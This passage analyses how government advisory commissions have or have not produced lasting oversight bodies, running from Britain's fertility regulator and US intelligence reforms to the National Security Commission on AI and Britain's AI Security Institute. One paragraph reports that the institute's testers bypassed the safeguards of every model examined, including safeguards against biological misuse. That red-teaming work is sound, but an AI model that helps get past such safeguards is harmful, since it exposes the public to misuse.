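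The authority has since survived several proposals to abolish it or merge it with other regulators, and it was still publishing annual reports in July 2026. However, *Warnock and its contested legacy* calls for fundamental reform of the 1990 Act because technology and attitudes to donor conception have changed.

It is hard to say whether the committee caused the long delay of seven years. Ministers had a detailed proposal by 1984 but lacked a majority for it. If Parliament had settled the question in early 1985, it might well have passed something like Powell's ban, although fewer than half of all MPs voted on his bill. The delay gave supporters of research time to change people's minds, so opponents had good reason to resent it.

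### The Robb-Silberman Commission

In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress that he had found no evidence of any. Within days President Bush, who was running for re-election, created a commission on intelligence about such weapons, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. Democrats complained that its mandate left out how the White House had used the intelligence. The commission reported in March 2005 with 74 proposals, and the *New York Times* suggested that the report had not been worth publishing.

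Two of the proposals would reorganise powerful agencies. The commission wanted the FBI to combine its intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into one service and give the new director of national intelligence authority over that service's budget. It also wanted the Justice Department to put its national security work under a new assistant attorney general. *Intelligence at Home*, a chapter of the commission's report, named the office and the two sections that the department should move.

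Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, opposed the change to his agency, and Justice Department officials were divided about the change to their department. Silberman seems to have expected this. He told reporters that the FBI had strong views about how to organise the world but that "this will be up to the president" (Los Angeles Times, 2005).

Bush ordered agency heads to tell Frances Townsend, his homeland security adviser, how they planned to carry out each recommendation. She met them often and pressed them on the recommendations they resisted. By the end of June, the White House had accepted 70 of the 74, according to PBS's *White House Orders Intelligence Changes Based on WMD Report* (2005). The FBI had its national security branch within a year of the report, and a law of March 2006 provided for the new assistant attorney general.

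The evidence that the commission caused these changes is unusually good. Tama interviewed officials who said that the White House had not considered such large reorganisations before the report. "They wouldn't have happened but for the commission," one Justice Department official told him. A senior FBI official agreed that the report had led Bush to act, and admitted that the bureau had been against it. Given that opposition, the official had little reason to exaggerate the commission's importance. Still, Tama's account relies on a few people's memories of these decisions two to four years later.

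The new branch and division mostly rearranged people and powers that the government already had, which helps explain why they were set up so quickly. But reorganisation doesn't guarantee better work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Justice Dept National Security Division Draws Criticism* reported that some intelligence officials found the division biased towards the FBI, or too slow for intelligence work. A president could bring a government's AI specialists together just as quickly, but moving people between departments won't create a legal power to inspect AI companies if no department already has one.

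### The 9/11 Commission's director and its privacy board

The 9/11 Commission also proposed a single director to manage the country's intelligence agencies. *How to Do It?*, a chapter of its 2004 report, described how the FBI, the Defense Department and the new Department of Homeland Security had taken on much larger roles against terrorism, alongside the CIA. Congress created the director's post that December, five months after the report, but with less control over budgets and staff than the commission had asked for.

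The ten former members of the 9/11 Commission raised private money for the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, which pressed for their recommendations and graded the government on each. Its last report card, in December 2005, included five Fs and one A-minus. The post of Director of National Intelligence, which the commission had recommended, still exists.

The law that created the director also created a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to protect people's rights while the government fought terrorism. *Privacy Protection* (Relyea, 2005) describes a board that was weak at first. It was part of the president's office, and the president could dismiss its five members at will. It could not issue subpoenas and could only ask the attorney general for help in getting information from people outside the federal government.

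President Bush's first budget documents after the law passed included no money for the board. A later document included a request for $750,000, and Congress doubled the amount. Bush did not announce his choices for the board until June 2005, about a month after senators from both parties asked the White House for a timetable. Congress made the board an independent agency in 2007, but it remained obscure for years.

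The board and the director came from the same disaster, commission and law, and the same former members campaigned for both, so their shared origins and supporters can't explain why they fared so differently. A likelier explanation is that a president needs an intelligence director for daily work but has little reason to rush to appoint people who will check on the president's agencies. Pressure from a crisis may be enough to pass a law, but someone has to fill the posts and request the money months later, when fewer people are paying attention.

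### How a privacy agency became a study

In July 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, on the personal files that organisations were moving onto computers. It proposed a "Code of Fair Information Practice" with five principles:

1. No one should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People should be able to find out what their records contain and how organisations use them.
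3. People should be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People should be able to correct their records.
5. Organisations should make sure that their data are reliable and prevent misuse.

The advisers wanted Congress to make the code law and enforce it with penalties and lawsuits, but they did not ask for a new agency. A group of senators led by Sam Ervin proposed one in a 1974 bill, and Congress scaled back their proposal.

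| Stage | Proposed body | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ervin's bill as introduced | Federal Privacy Board | Investigate governments and private organisations, and order violators to stop |
| Senate committee's version, September 1974 | Privacy Protection Commission of five experts, with professional staff | Inspect federal data systems, issue subpoenas and report violations, but not issue orders |
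| House bill | None | Nothing |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Privacy Protection Study Commission of seven members | Study the issue for two years and make recommendations |

The committee explained its changes in *Protecting Individual Privacy in Federal Gathering, Use and Disclosure of Information* (1974). It did not think it had enough evidence to justify broad regulatory powers, and it expected companies to cooperate voluntarily. It also hoped agencies would behave better if they knew Congress might add those powers later. Many businesses had opposed the bill's original coverage of private organisations, but most supported a study or at least did not object to one. The administration opposed even the weaker commission.

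Alan Westin, who had directed a study of data banks for the National Academy of Sciences, warned the senators that if they waited, organisations would build systems that were "extremely costly to alter". But he also thought it impractical to regulate so many private files at once, and recommended a national commission to examine them. The two views were consistent because the government's own files were easier to regulate. The Senate Committee on Government Operations took a similar position, but still insisted there was an "urgent need" for permanent expert staff.

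Negotiators dropped those staff in the final week of the session, when they had to reconcile the Senate's commission with a House bill that had no oversight body. They agreed on a temporary study commission. This was displacement, although Congress also passed a substantial law, the Privacy Act, which let people see and correct many of the files that federal agencies held on them, and sue if an agency refused. The act applied much of the 1973 advisers' code to federal records but created no agency to oversee it. Ervin retired from the Senate that winter.

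The temporary study commission started work in June 1975 and published 162 recommendations in July 1977. One was to create a permanent, independent federal body to monitor and investigate privacy practices and advise on policy. This proposal was close to what the Senate committee had originally wanted.

The commission closed that year. According to Relyea, members of the next Congress introduced about 200 bills based on its report, but the major ones, on insurance and medical records, failed. Strong opposition to them discouraged similar attempts for several years.

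Another temporary commission that Congress created in 1974, the Commission on Federal Paperwork, did lead to a permanent office. Its 1977 report proposed a new office to coordinate how the government collects and manages information, and in 1980 Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Two sitting members of Congress had chaired the commission, and one, Representative Frank Horton, was still in the House to support its proposals. The office also brought together work the government was already doing and was meant to reduce paperwork, so industry had much less to fear from it than from new privacy rules.

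The 1980 law also made the president's budget office responsible for privacy guidance and monitoring compliance with the Privacy Act. The senators had decided against putting the privacy experts there in 1974 because they wanted them to be independent of the president's staff.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because legislators were relying on the president's experts to judge the president's own proposals. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that members of Congress were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The office was a standing adviser from the beginning, so it is more useful for studying how an institution survives than how a temporary body creates one.

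The design of the Office of Technology Assessment dealt with several common weaknesses of advisory bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a governing board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. Federal agencies had to give the office information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. The office grew from 42 staff and a $2 million budget in 1974 to about 190 employees and $22 million in 1995, and it published roughly 750 studies and papers. New York City's task force on automated decisions had no comparable structure, powers or resources.

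The office could not make rules or otherwise act on its findings, and its reports set out options for Congress without recommending one. The lack of recommendations was meant to keep the office useful to both parties, but it also made the office's influence hard to demonstrate, because a legislator who used a report to choose between two options might not credit the office.

Critics most often complained that the office was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and sometimes arrived after Congress had decided. Some legislators thought other agencies could do the same work. Others thought the office was biased, especially after it published a study questioning whether President Reagan's proposed missile defences would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the study in a 1984 paper that also praised the office's independence and quality controls. Representative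 Rush Holt, a physicist, later replied that the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as its supporters claimed.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 election and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. In March 1995, Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee for Congress's budget, said he intended to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995). The office cost less than 1% of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on the legislative branch, but closing it would provide 11% of the $200 million that Senate leaders wanted to save in a year.

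The office's Republican board chairman, Amo Houghton, worked with influential members of both parties, including the Democrat Vic Fazio and the Republican senator Ted Stevens, to restore its funding. The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). In the Senate, an attempt to save the office lost by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close it. It shut on 29 September 1995, a day after Houghton thanked its staff on behalf of Congress in *In Memoriam* (1995).

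Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. It has repeatedly chosen not to. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over some of the work of the closed Office of Technology Assessment. In 2002, Congress funded a trial technology assessment at GAO on using fingerprints and other biometrics at borders. GAO produced 16 assessments by 2019, then opened a larger science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. After the closure, Congress had much less technical advice of its own for years, and it lost a staff that had taken two decades to build.

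### Which features matter

Cases chosen for their outcome cannot prove what caused it. Suppose 100 advisory bodies propose a permanent institution, and 80 of them describe it in detail. Governments create eight of those 80 institutions and two of the other 20. Someone who studied only the ten successes would find a detailed design in eight of them and might conclude that the detail caused the success, even though the success rate is 10% with or without a detailed design. The failures included here are a partial check, but there are too few to establish a cause.

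| Institution | Specific design | Interim body | Main sponsor | Continued advocacy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility authority | Yes | Yes, for six years | The government | Scientists and disability charities | About half from fees |
| FBI branch and Justice Department division | Yes | No | President Bush | White House staff | The FBI's budget for the branch; a separate budget line for the division |
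| Director of national intelligence | Yes | No | Members of Congress, then Bush | Former commissioners | Its own budget, with limited control over the agencies' |
| Privacy agency (never created) | Yes, in the 1974 bill | No | Senator Ervin, who retired | Sponsors of some 200 bills | None |
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed) | Yes | No | Legislators from both parties | Its board | An annual vote in Congress |

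A specific design isn't enough on its own, since both the successes and the failures had one. But it probably helps once someone powerful wants to act. Bush's staff could ask the FBI for a date by which it would merge three named divisions, which would have been harder if the commission had only urged better coordination.

Only Britain had an interim body. When MPs voted in 1990, this voluntary body had been licensing clinics and laboratories for five years, so it was hard to argue that licensing was impossible. But a voluntary body can also make a law seem unnecessary. If the scientists had felt safe from a ban in 1985, they might have been happy to keep regulating themselves. The American government's voluntary reviews of AI models could likewise make a law easier to pass or make it seem unnecessary.

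Every success had a sponsor, but so did the technology office. A sponsor's power over objectors seems to matter more than enthusiasm. Bush could overrule Mueller because the FBI's director works under the president. The technology office's sponsors, Houghton and Stevens, were senior Republicans, but they had to persuade a majority of their colleagues and narrowly failed. A sponsor may also leave office, as Ervin did when he retired, and this risk is greater when an advisory body takes years to report.

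Continued advocacy doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures very well either. The sponsors of 200 privacy bills also pushed for change, but they faced insurance and medical companies that were content with the existing law, and they had no allies as sympathetic as the families whom Progress brought into the British debate. The 9/11 Commission's former members had the support of families of people killed in the attacks. Advisers who plan to keep campaigning might want to consider who would join them.

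The technology office's separate budget gave its opponents a single line to delete, although a separate budget is supposed to protect an institution's independence. No other activity had to stop immediately when Congress closed the office. The Justice Department's division also had its own budget line, but the government needed it to process applications for domestic surveillance. The fertility authority was hard to close for a similar reason. Clinics paid half its costs and could not legally operate without its licences, so if Parliament had abolished it, someone else would have had to issue them.

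Professional staff may also help before an institution exists. *Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis on the investigations into the Columbia space shuttle disaster and the Iraq war, found that an aggressive staff was a major reason for a commission's success. Members gained credibility when their staff uncovered and publicised the government's mistakes, although agencies still resisted and reforms were usually partial. The technology office's fate suggests that good staff help much less when their own funding is in dispute.

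People's expectations of what would happen without a new institution may explain more than any of these features. British scientists feared a ban on their research, so they wanted a regulator that could license it. A ban on funding similarly gave scientists a reason to want the human-subjects commission's advice. American insurers could carry on as before if Congress did nothing, and they opposed the privacy bills.

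It is easy to find a pattern like this in a handful of cases once their outcomes are known, so it needs testing on new cases, including AI. If the pattern holds, AI companies will support a regulator with real powers mainly when they expect something worse without it, such as a ban on a profitable product or different rules in every state.

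## What became of the advice of national AI bodies

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the US president and Congress from 2018 to 2021, and Congress wrote an unusual amount of its advice into law. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce made few recommendations and had much less success getting advice adopted, but it built much more oversight capacity by becoming a permanent institute that tests AI models.

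### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in August 2018, through the annual act that authorises US defence spending, to find ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for defence and national security. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that later sued the commission, notes that Congress listed nine subjects for review, including ethics. Congress gave the commission a broad mandate but assumed that the country needed more AI.

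Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon chose two and the Commerce Department chose one, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Four other members worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete to sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Including Schmidt and two investors, seven of the 15 came from industry, about the same share as on the European Union's expert group. The rest included a university president, several heads of research organisations and a former communications regulator.

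The commission had far more resources than most advisory bodies. Its charter provided for about $5 million a year and 26 staff. By the end, NSCAI's *Staff List* named 44 people, not counting 23 interns. Two of the 44 worked only on relations with Congress, and three were serving military officers. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked government departments for lending civilian and military personnel. He also mentioned classified briefings, so the commission could see some of the government's secret work on AI.

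The commissioners heard from Jordan Tama at their first full meeting, in March 2019. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019) gave them a forecast based on how often the US government had adopted the main recommendations of 55 earlier national security commissions.

| Type of commission | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis commissions | 56% | 15% | 29% |
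| Agenda commissions | 31% | 17% | 52% |

The AI commission was an agenda commission, so Tama and Kirchhoff told its members to expect some government action on about half of their recommendations. They added that the best agenda commissions had done as well as important crisis commissions.

The government released the memo with nearly all of its practical advice on staffing, coalition building and the timing of reports blacked out. One suggestion that remains is to take a wide view of the subject, which is surprising because Tama had found that narrow mandates do better. Kirchhoff was then working for Schmidt Futures, the commission chair's philanthropic venture.

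### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The memo is public only because EPIC went to court. In its first year the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings. The full 15-member commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, without announcing any of these meetings in the *Federal Register* or letting the public attend.

EPIC asked the Pentagon for records and access to meetings in February 2019, made a similar request to the commission that September, and sued both later that month. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release existing records on request, and on the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

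The commission argued that it could not be subject to both laws. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was an agency under the first law. Six months later, in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), he ruled that the second law applied too and ordered the commission to open its meetings. He wrote that the duties were "complementary, not conflicting" because one looked backward and the other forward. The two sides settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

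The commissioners later presented openness as one of their two guiding principles. Their *Final Report* (2021) cites five public meetings with about 15 hours of discussion, more than 2,500 pages of released records, and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, but its account of this openness omits the court order.

The order also came late. EPIC waited more than 15 months from its first request, and under the original law the commission would have closed four months after the ruling, but Congress gave it another year. By June 2020 the commission had issued two reports and its first set of quarterly recommendations, so it had probably developed some of the advice in the next defence act in private. A short-lived body can easily finish its work before a court enforces the rules on openness.

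Opening the meetings doesn't seem to have prevented agreement, since the commissioners still reached consensus on their final report. But the commission's working groups could probably still meet in private, so members may have settled their hardest disagreements there.

### Writing bills for Congress

The AI commission did much of the work of turning its report into law itself, while most advisory bodies hand over a report and hope that someone else will do this.

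The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) gave advice every quarter rather than only at the end of its work. In its *First Quarter Recommendations*, it argued that a fast-changing technology needed a "dynamic approach". It timed the advice to fit the yearly cycle in which Congress authorises programmes and sets budgets, so a proposal that arrived in spring could go into that year's defence bill.

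The commission also supplied draft legislation and executive orders with its 756-page final report. A sponsor can file finished text as an amendment the same day, whereas a congressional aide given only a recommendation to "strengthen AI leadership at the Pentagon" has to find the relevant statute, decide what to change and write the amendment. Finished text helps most on technical subjects, where few aides know enough to draft it.

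Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, had created the commission, and they added several of its interim recommendations to the defence act for 2021, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The next year they secured nearly a dozen more amendments in the House committee's version of the bill. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* describes these as direct recommendations from the commission. Langevin chaired the responsible subcommittee, and Stefanik was one of the most senior Republicans in the House.

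Putting the AI provisions in the annual defence authorisation act also helped them become law. Congress has passed such an act every year since 1961, while most other bills fail. President Trump vetoed the act for 2021 over provisions unrelated to AI, but Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The bill was 4,517 pages long, and probably few legislators based their vote on the AI provisions.

Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that she had seen "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body writing policy and legislation from the sidelines". The commission recommended that the Pentagon build an internal AI platform on services from approved cloud companies and use commercial AI to automate office work. Commissioners' employers could expect to compete for the work in both cases.

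Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies, academics and allies. A spokesperson for Schmidt said Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork. EPIC obtained commissioners' disclosure forms, including a 38-page one from Schmidt, but the government had blacked out the details, so outsiders could not check the lawyers' review.

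### Did Congress put its advice into 190 laws?

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that the commission's recommendations appeared in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone, a figure that is almost certainly wrong.

The WIRED article that The Batch was summarising gives the number as 19, and The Batch gives this correct figure later in its own article, citing the commission's former spokesperson. The 19 were recommendations, not laws, and all were included in the 2021 defence act. ExecutiveGov (2021), also citing the commission, put the number at "over 19", so someone may have added a zero by mistake.

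Congress passes too few laws for the larger figure to be possible. The infrastructure act that President Biden signed on 15 November 2021 was the 58th public law of the Congress that opened that January. About 60 bills from the previous Congress, including the defence act, had become law in the first two weeks of the year. That makes about 120 laws on all subjects by mid-November, and most had nothing to do with AI.

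Even the correct figure is a poor measure of oversight capacity, because it gives a new office and a new reporting requirement equal weight. It isn't an adoption rate either, since it leaves out the recommendations that Congress ignored.

Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) describes 20 AI provisions in the act. It doesn't identify which came from the commission, but sorting all 20 by their main effect gives a good idea of what Congress was willing to do.

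| Main effect | Provisions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creates an office or centre | 2 | National AI Initiative Office; an AI centre at the weather and oceans agency |
| Creates or permits a committee, council or task force | 6 | National AI Advisory Committee; a Pentagon steering committee |
| Supports research and education | 3 | AI research institutes; an Energy Department research programme |
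| Sets up a national programme or gives the standards institute new duties | 3 | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
| Changes how the Pentagon manages, buys or hires for AI | 5 | Its AI centre reports to the deputy secretary of defence |
| Orders a study | 1 | The effect of AI on jobs |
| Gives an agency power over private AI developers | 0 | None |

The list omits two measures that The Batch mentions, one on testing recruits' computational thinking and one on training personnel departments to recruit AI specialists. Neither would give the government any power over an AI company.

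Only two of the 20 provisions created an office. The National AI Initiative Office was to coordinate AI activities across the government, and the weather agency's centre was to organise its AI research and data. Neither had the job of checking whether AI systems were safe. Six provisions created or permitted another committee, council or task force.

The act also authorised funding without providing the money. Congress must do that in a separate appropriations act, and a newly authorised research programme can go unfunded for years.

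In the provision that did most for oversight, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a framework for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The institute published it as a voluntary guide, which many American states now use as a model. The guide gives officials a method for examining AI systems but no authority to examine them.

It is also unclear how much credit the commission deserves for the act. Stanford HAI, a university institute, reports that it had a leading role in shaping the legislation on a national AI research resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Bajraktari later described the resource as a recommendation of the commission. Both accounts may be right, since support from two respected organizations makes a proposal easier to pass.

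The commission's influence on the Pentagon's organisation is clearer. WIRED lists the promotion of the AI centre's director among the measures Congress adopted on the commission's advice. The Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office in 2022, and that office's head also reported to the deputy secretary at first. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The reporting line to the deputy secretary therefore continued after both the commission and the centre had ended, but it lasted less than five years.

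### Faster adoption and weak safeguards

Much of the commission's advice was about getting the government to adopt AI faster, not about oversight. Bajraktari wrote that members of Congress had worked with the commission "to accelerate our government's adoption of AI". Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, told WIRED that the recommendations leaned heavily towards deploying AI rather than constraining it.

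The two aims can overlap. The Pentagon cannot test an AI system properly without people who understand it, and an engineer hired to install software could also find its faults. But those engineers mostly see systems that the Pentagon builds or buys, and the commission did not propose that they inspect anyone else's.

According to EPIC, the final report did urge the government to require risk assessments, create an independent auditor for AI systems, and let the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board oversee AI. But the board was weak. Presidents had neglected it for years after Congress created it, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its members, leaving it with too few to make decisions.

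The commission also proposed a task force to recommend legal limits on the government's use of AI. After two years of study, it was leaving the hardest question to another advisory body. EPIC had warned it not to "kick the can down the road", because governments and campaigners had already done much of the groundwork for regulation. The commission's mandate included ethics and the risks of military AI, and it had enough staff to draft specific limits if members had wanted them, though it could argue that Congress had asked it how to advance AI for defence, not how to limit it.

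Congress improved on the usual response to such reports. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, a part of the next defence act reproduced by ETO AGORA, required the secretary of defence to report annually for two years on every recommendation that concerned the Pentagon. For each one he intended to carry out, he had to give a timetable and list the money or legal authority it needed. He also had to justify any conclusion that a recommendation was inadvisable or unfeasible, and identify those the Pentagon was already carrying out for other reasons.

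That last requirement is unusual and valuable, because an honest report would show which policies were real changes and which the Pentagon had already planned. The law also required an annual briefing that covered spending, so legislators could tell whether the Pentagon had funded its promises. But the secretary had to report to the congressional defence committees, not the public, and the duty ended after two years.

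### What the commissioners and staff did next

The commission left itself time to promote its report, publishing it in March 2021 and closing in October. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that the commission would use those six months or so to get "low-hanging fruit" adopted and specific proposals into the next defence bill. He said he was relying on the White House and Congress for the "big moves".

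Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Bajraktari became its chief executive and Work joined its board. The former members of the 9/11 Commission had also kept campaigning after it closed, but Schmidt's organisation had a wider purpose that included new research on AI and the economy.

Others went into government. Jason Matheny, a commissioner, joined the White House staff in 2021. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, one of the commission's researchers, later co-chaired the federal task force that planned the national AI research resource. Officials on loan from agencies could take what they had learned back to their old jobs. This adds to the government's expertise, though the gain is hard to measure and easily lost when people move on.

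The biggest proposals, such as the research resource, took a long time. In late 2023, *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* still asked senators to establish and fund the resource. It also asked for $32 billion for non-military AI research, another of the commission's proposals. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* endorsed that amount as an annual target, to reach "as soon as possible". Three years after the commission proposed it, the figure had the support of the Senate's majority leader but was still a target.

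The commission therefore had the most success with changes that cost little and did not restrict AI companies. Moving an official up the Pentagon's hierarchy took a few lines in a bill that was certain to pass, while spending $32 billion a year would have required cutting other spending or borrowing.

In his statement, Bajraktari also went further on regulation than the commission had in its main proposals. He suggested that existing regulators focus on the uses of AI with the most serious consequences, and that a central authority could eventually cover the gaps between them. If the commission had included draft text for such an authority in its final report, Congress would have had a specific proposal for a regulator in 2021.

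### Britain's AI Council

Britain's AI Council looked much more like an ordinary advisory body. The government set it up in 2019 with about 20 members from companies, universities and public bodies. Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, chaired it, and civil servants in the Office for AI supported it. Canada's new national council has a similar arrangement.

In January 2021 the council published its *AI Roadmap*, which made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data, public trust and the use of AI in business and government. The most important was for a national AI strategy, which ministers published that September.

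The government adopted this recommendation quickly, and the council may have helped to shape the strategy. But a government that appoints an AI council is probably already interested in an AI strategy, so adopting the recommendation did not require a change of mind. A strategy also doesn't give officials the power or skill to examine an AI system.

The government closed the council in 2023 and lost some useful contacts and advice. It lost little oversight capacity, because the council had no technical staff of its own and no right to see companies' models.

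### The Frontier AI Taskforce and the institute it became

In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, with £100 million in initial funding. It soon renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and reported to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary.

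Hogarth spent his first months hiring. In a progress report that September, he wrote that the department had employed just one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. The taskforce recruited academics such as Yarin Gal of Oxford and people with experience at leading AI companies. It also paid outside specialists to help test models for dangerous abilities, including assisting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In November, about seven months after the first announcement, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

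The government elected in 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, narrowed its focus to serious risks such as crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Unlike the institute, the AI Council never faced a change of ruling party or purpose.

In 2025 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, more than ten times the continuing annual budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute. It can pay researchers much more than most civil servants earn, but far less than AI companies pay.

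The institute's access to models depends on the companies' agreement. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. In spring 2024 journalists reported that several companies had still not let the institute test models before release. In November and December 2024, the institute published tests of a new Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1, which it and its American counterpart had carried out before the models were released.

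By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. An outside council that met a few times a year could not have produced that result, which a legislator could use to judge whether companies' safeguards were improving.

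The UK's AI Security Institute can sometimes change what companies do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed weaknesses that its testers reported. But it has no power to order a fix or delay a release, and a company can stop cooperating. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute guarantees its existence, budget or access to models, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament.

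### A taskforce that was not an advisory body

Despite its name, the Frontier AI Taskforce was closer to a small new government agency than an advisory body. Hogarth's taskforce could hire researchers, sign contracts and test models with the money it already had, without having to persuade someone else to act. It had its own external advisory board, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

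The British government built oversight capacity by paying for it directly, so its case is poor evidence that appointing advisers builds capacity. Counting the taskforce as an advisory success because of its name would mean comparing a £100 million technical team with an American state task force whose members meet in their spare time.

It also doesn't show that a permanent institute would have been harder to create from the start. The temporary taskforce may have helped, because it let Hogarth recruit quickly and gave Sunak a working team to announce at an international summit on AI safety. Britain's voluntary licensing of fertility clinics had helped in the same way before Parliament created a regulator. But that regulator took over with legal powers that the AI institute lacks.

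Because the institute lacks powers, it may have become a substitute for legislation. In October 2023, a week before the summit, Sunak argued against rushing to regulate and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand. On that view, the institute had to come before the law. Labour then won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed them.

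The institute looks like a case of deferral, though an unusually productive one, because the government learned a great deal while it waited. It is not a clear case of displacement, since it did not replace a specific bill that was about to pass. The institute has also weakened the case for waiting any longer, because ministers can no longer say, as they reasonably could in 2023, that they have almost nobody who understands frontier models.

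### The National AI Advisory Committee

The US defence act for 2021 created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president and the new National AI Initiative Office. The commerce secretary appoints its members from universities, companies and civil society. Congress gave it a wide mandate, including American competitiveness, the state of AI science, jobs and international cooperation.

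The first members of the US National AI Advisory Committee took their seats in 2022. In their first report, a year later, they asked the White House to fill vacant AI leadership posts and give the National Institute of Standards and Technology more money for its work on AI. Both steps would have strengthened oversight, but the committee could neither appoint anyone nor provide the money. Unlike the National Security Commission on AI, it also had no legislative staff and no regular way to get its proposals into the annual defence bill.

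Congress also required a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, to consider bias, data security and legal standards. Its subject was narrower and concerned systems that already affected people, so its advice could be more specific. It recommended more testing and public reporting of the tools police use. However, state and local forces, which do most American policing, don't have to follow a federal committee's advice.

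### The House task force of 2024

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives appointed 12 members from each party to a task force on AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science, led it.

The task force published its report that December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, but endorsed no bill. The report covered 15 subjects, ranging from national security and civil rights to farming and health care, according to Government Technology. One chapter dealt with whether federal law should override state AI laws, probably the most disputed question.

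Its members were better placed to act than any outside adviser, because they could introduce bills and vote for them. But the report came out less than three weeks before that Congress ended, too late to help any AI bill still pending.

It's hard to call the House task force a deferral without knowing which bills members would otherwise have supported. It may have been useful mainly for teaching 24 legislators about AI. Unlike outside experts, who leave when a report is finished, they could use that knowledge for as long as they stayed in the House. But legislators are not technical staff, and the House gained no new ability to test an AI system.

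### The United Nations body and the scientific panel

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to an advisory body on AI. Its final report, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations. The first was to create an international scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.

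Member states agreed to create the panel within days, in the Global Digital Compact. They could not have negotiated it that quickly from scratch, and a draft from that April already included a scientific panel. But the advisers had proposed a similar function in their interim report of December 2023, which suggests that they influenced the draft, although other people were promoting the same idea.

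The General Assembly settled the panel's terms in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. That was about 28 months after the original advisers were appointed, which is fast for a permanent body that needs the support of so many governments.

The panel summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but its remit excludes military uses. Members serve three-year terms as individuals. Their reports could help countries that have few AI experts. But members cannot demand information from companies or governments, so to find out how a particular model behaves, they must rely on what developers and testers such as Britain's institute publish.

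### Capacity left by each body

The table compares what these bodies left behind. A body's own staff and funding count only if they continued in some form after it finished.

| Body | Legal powers | Skilled staff | Access to non-public information | Secure funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
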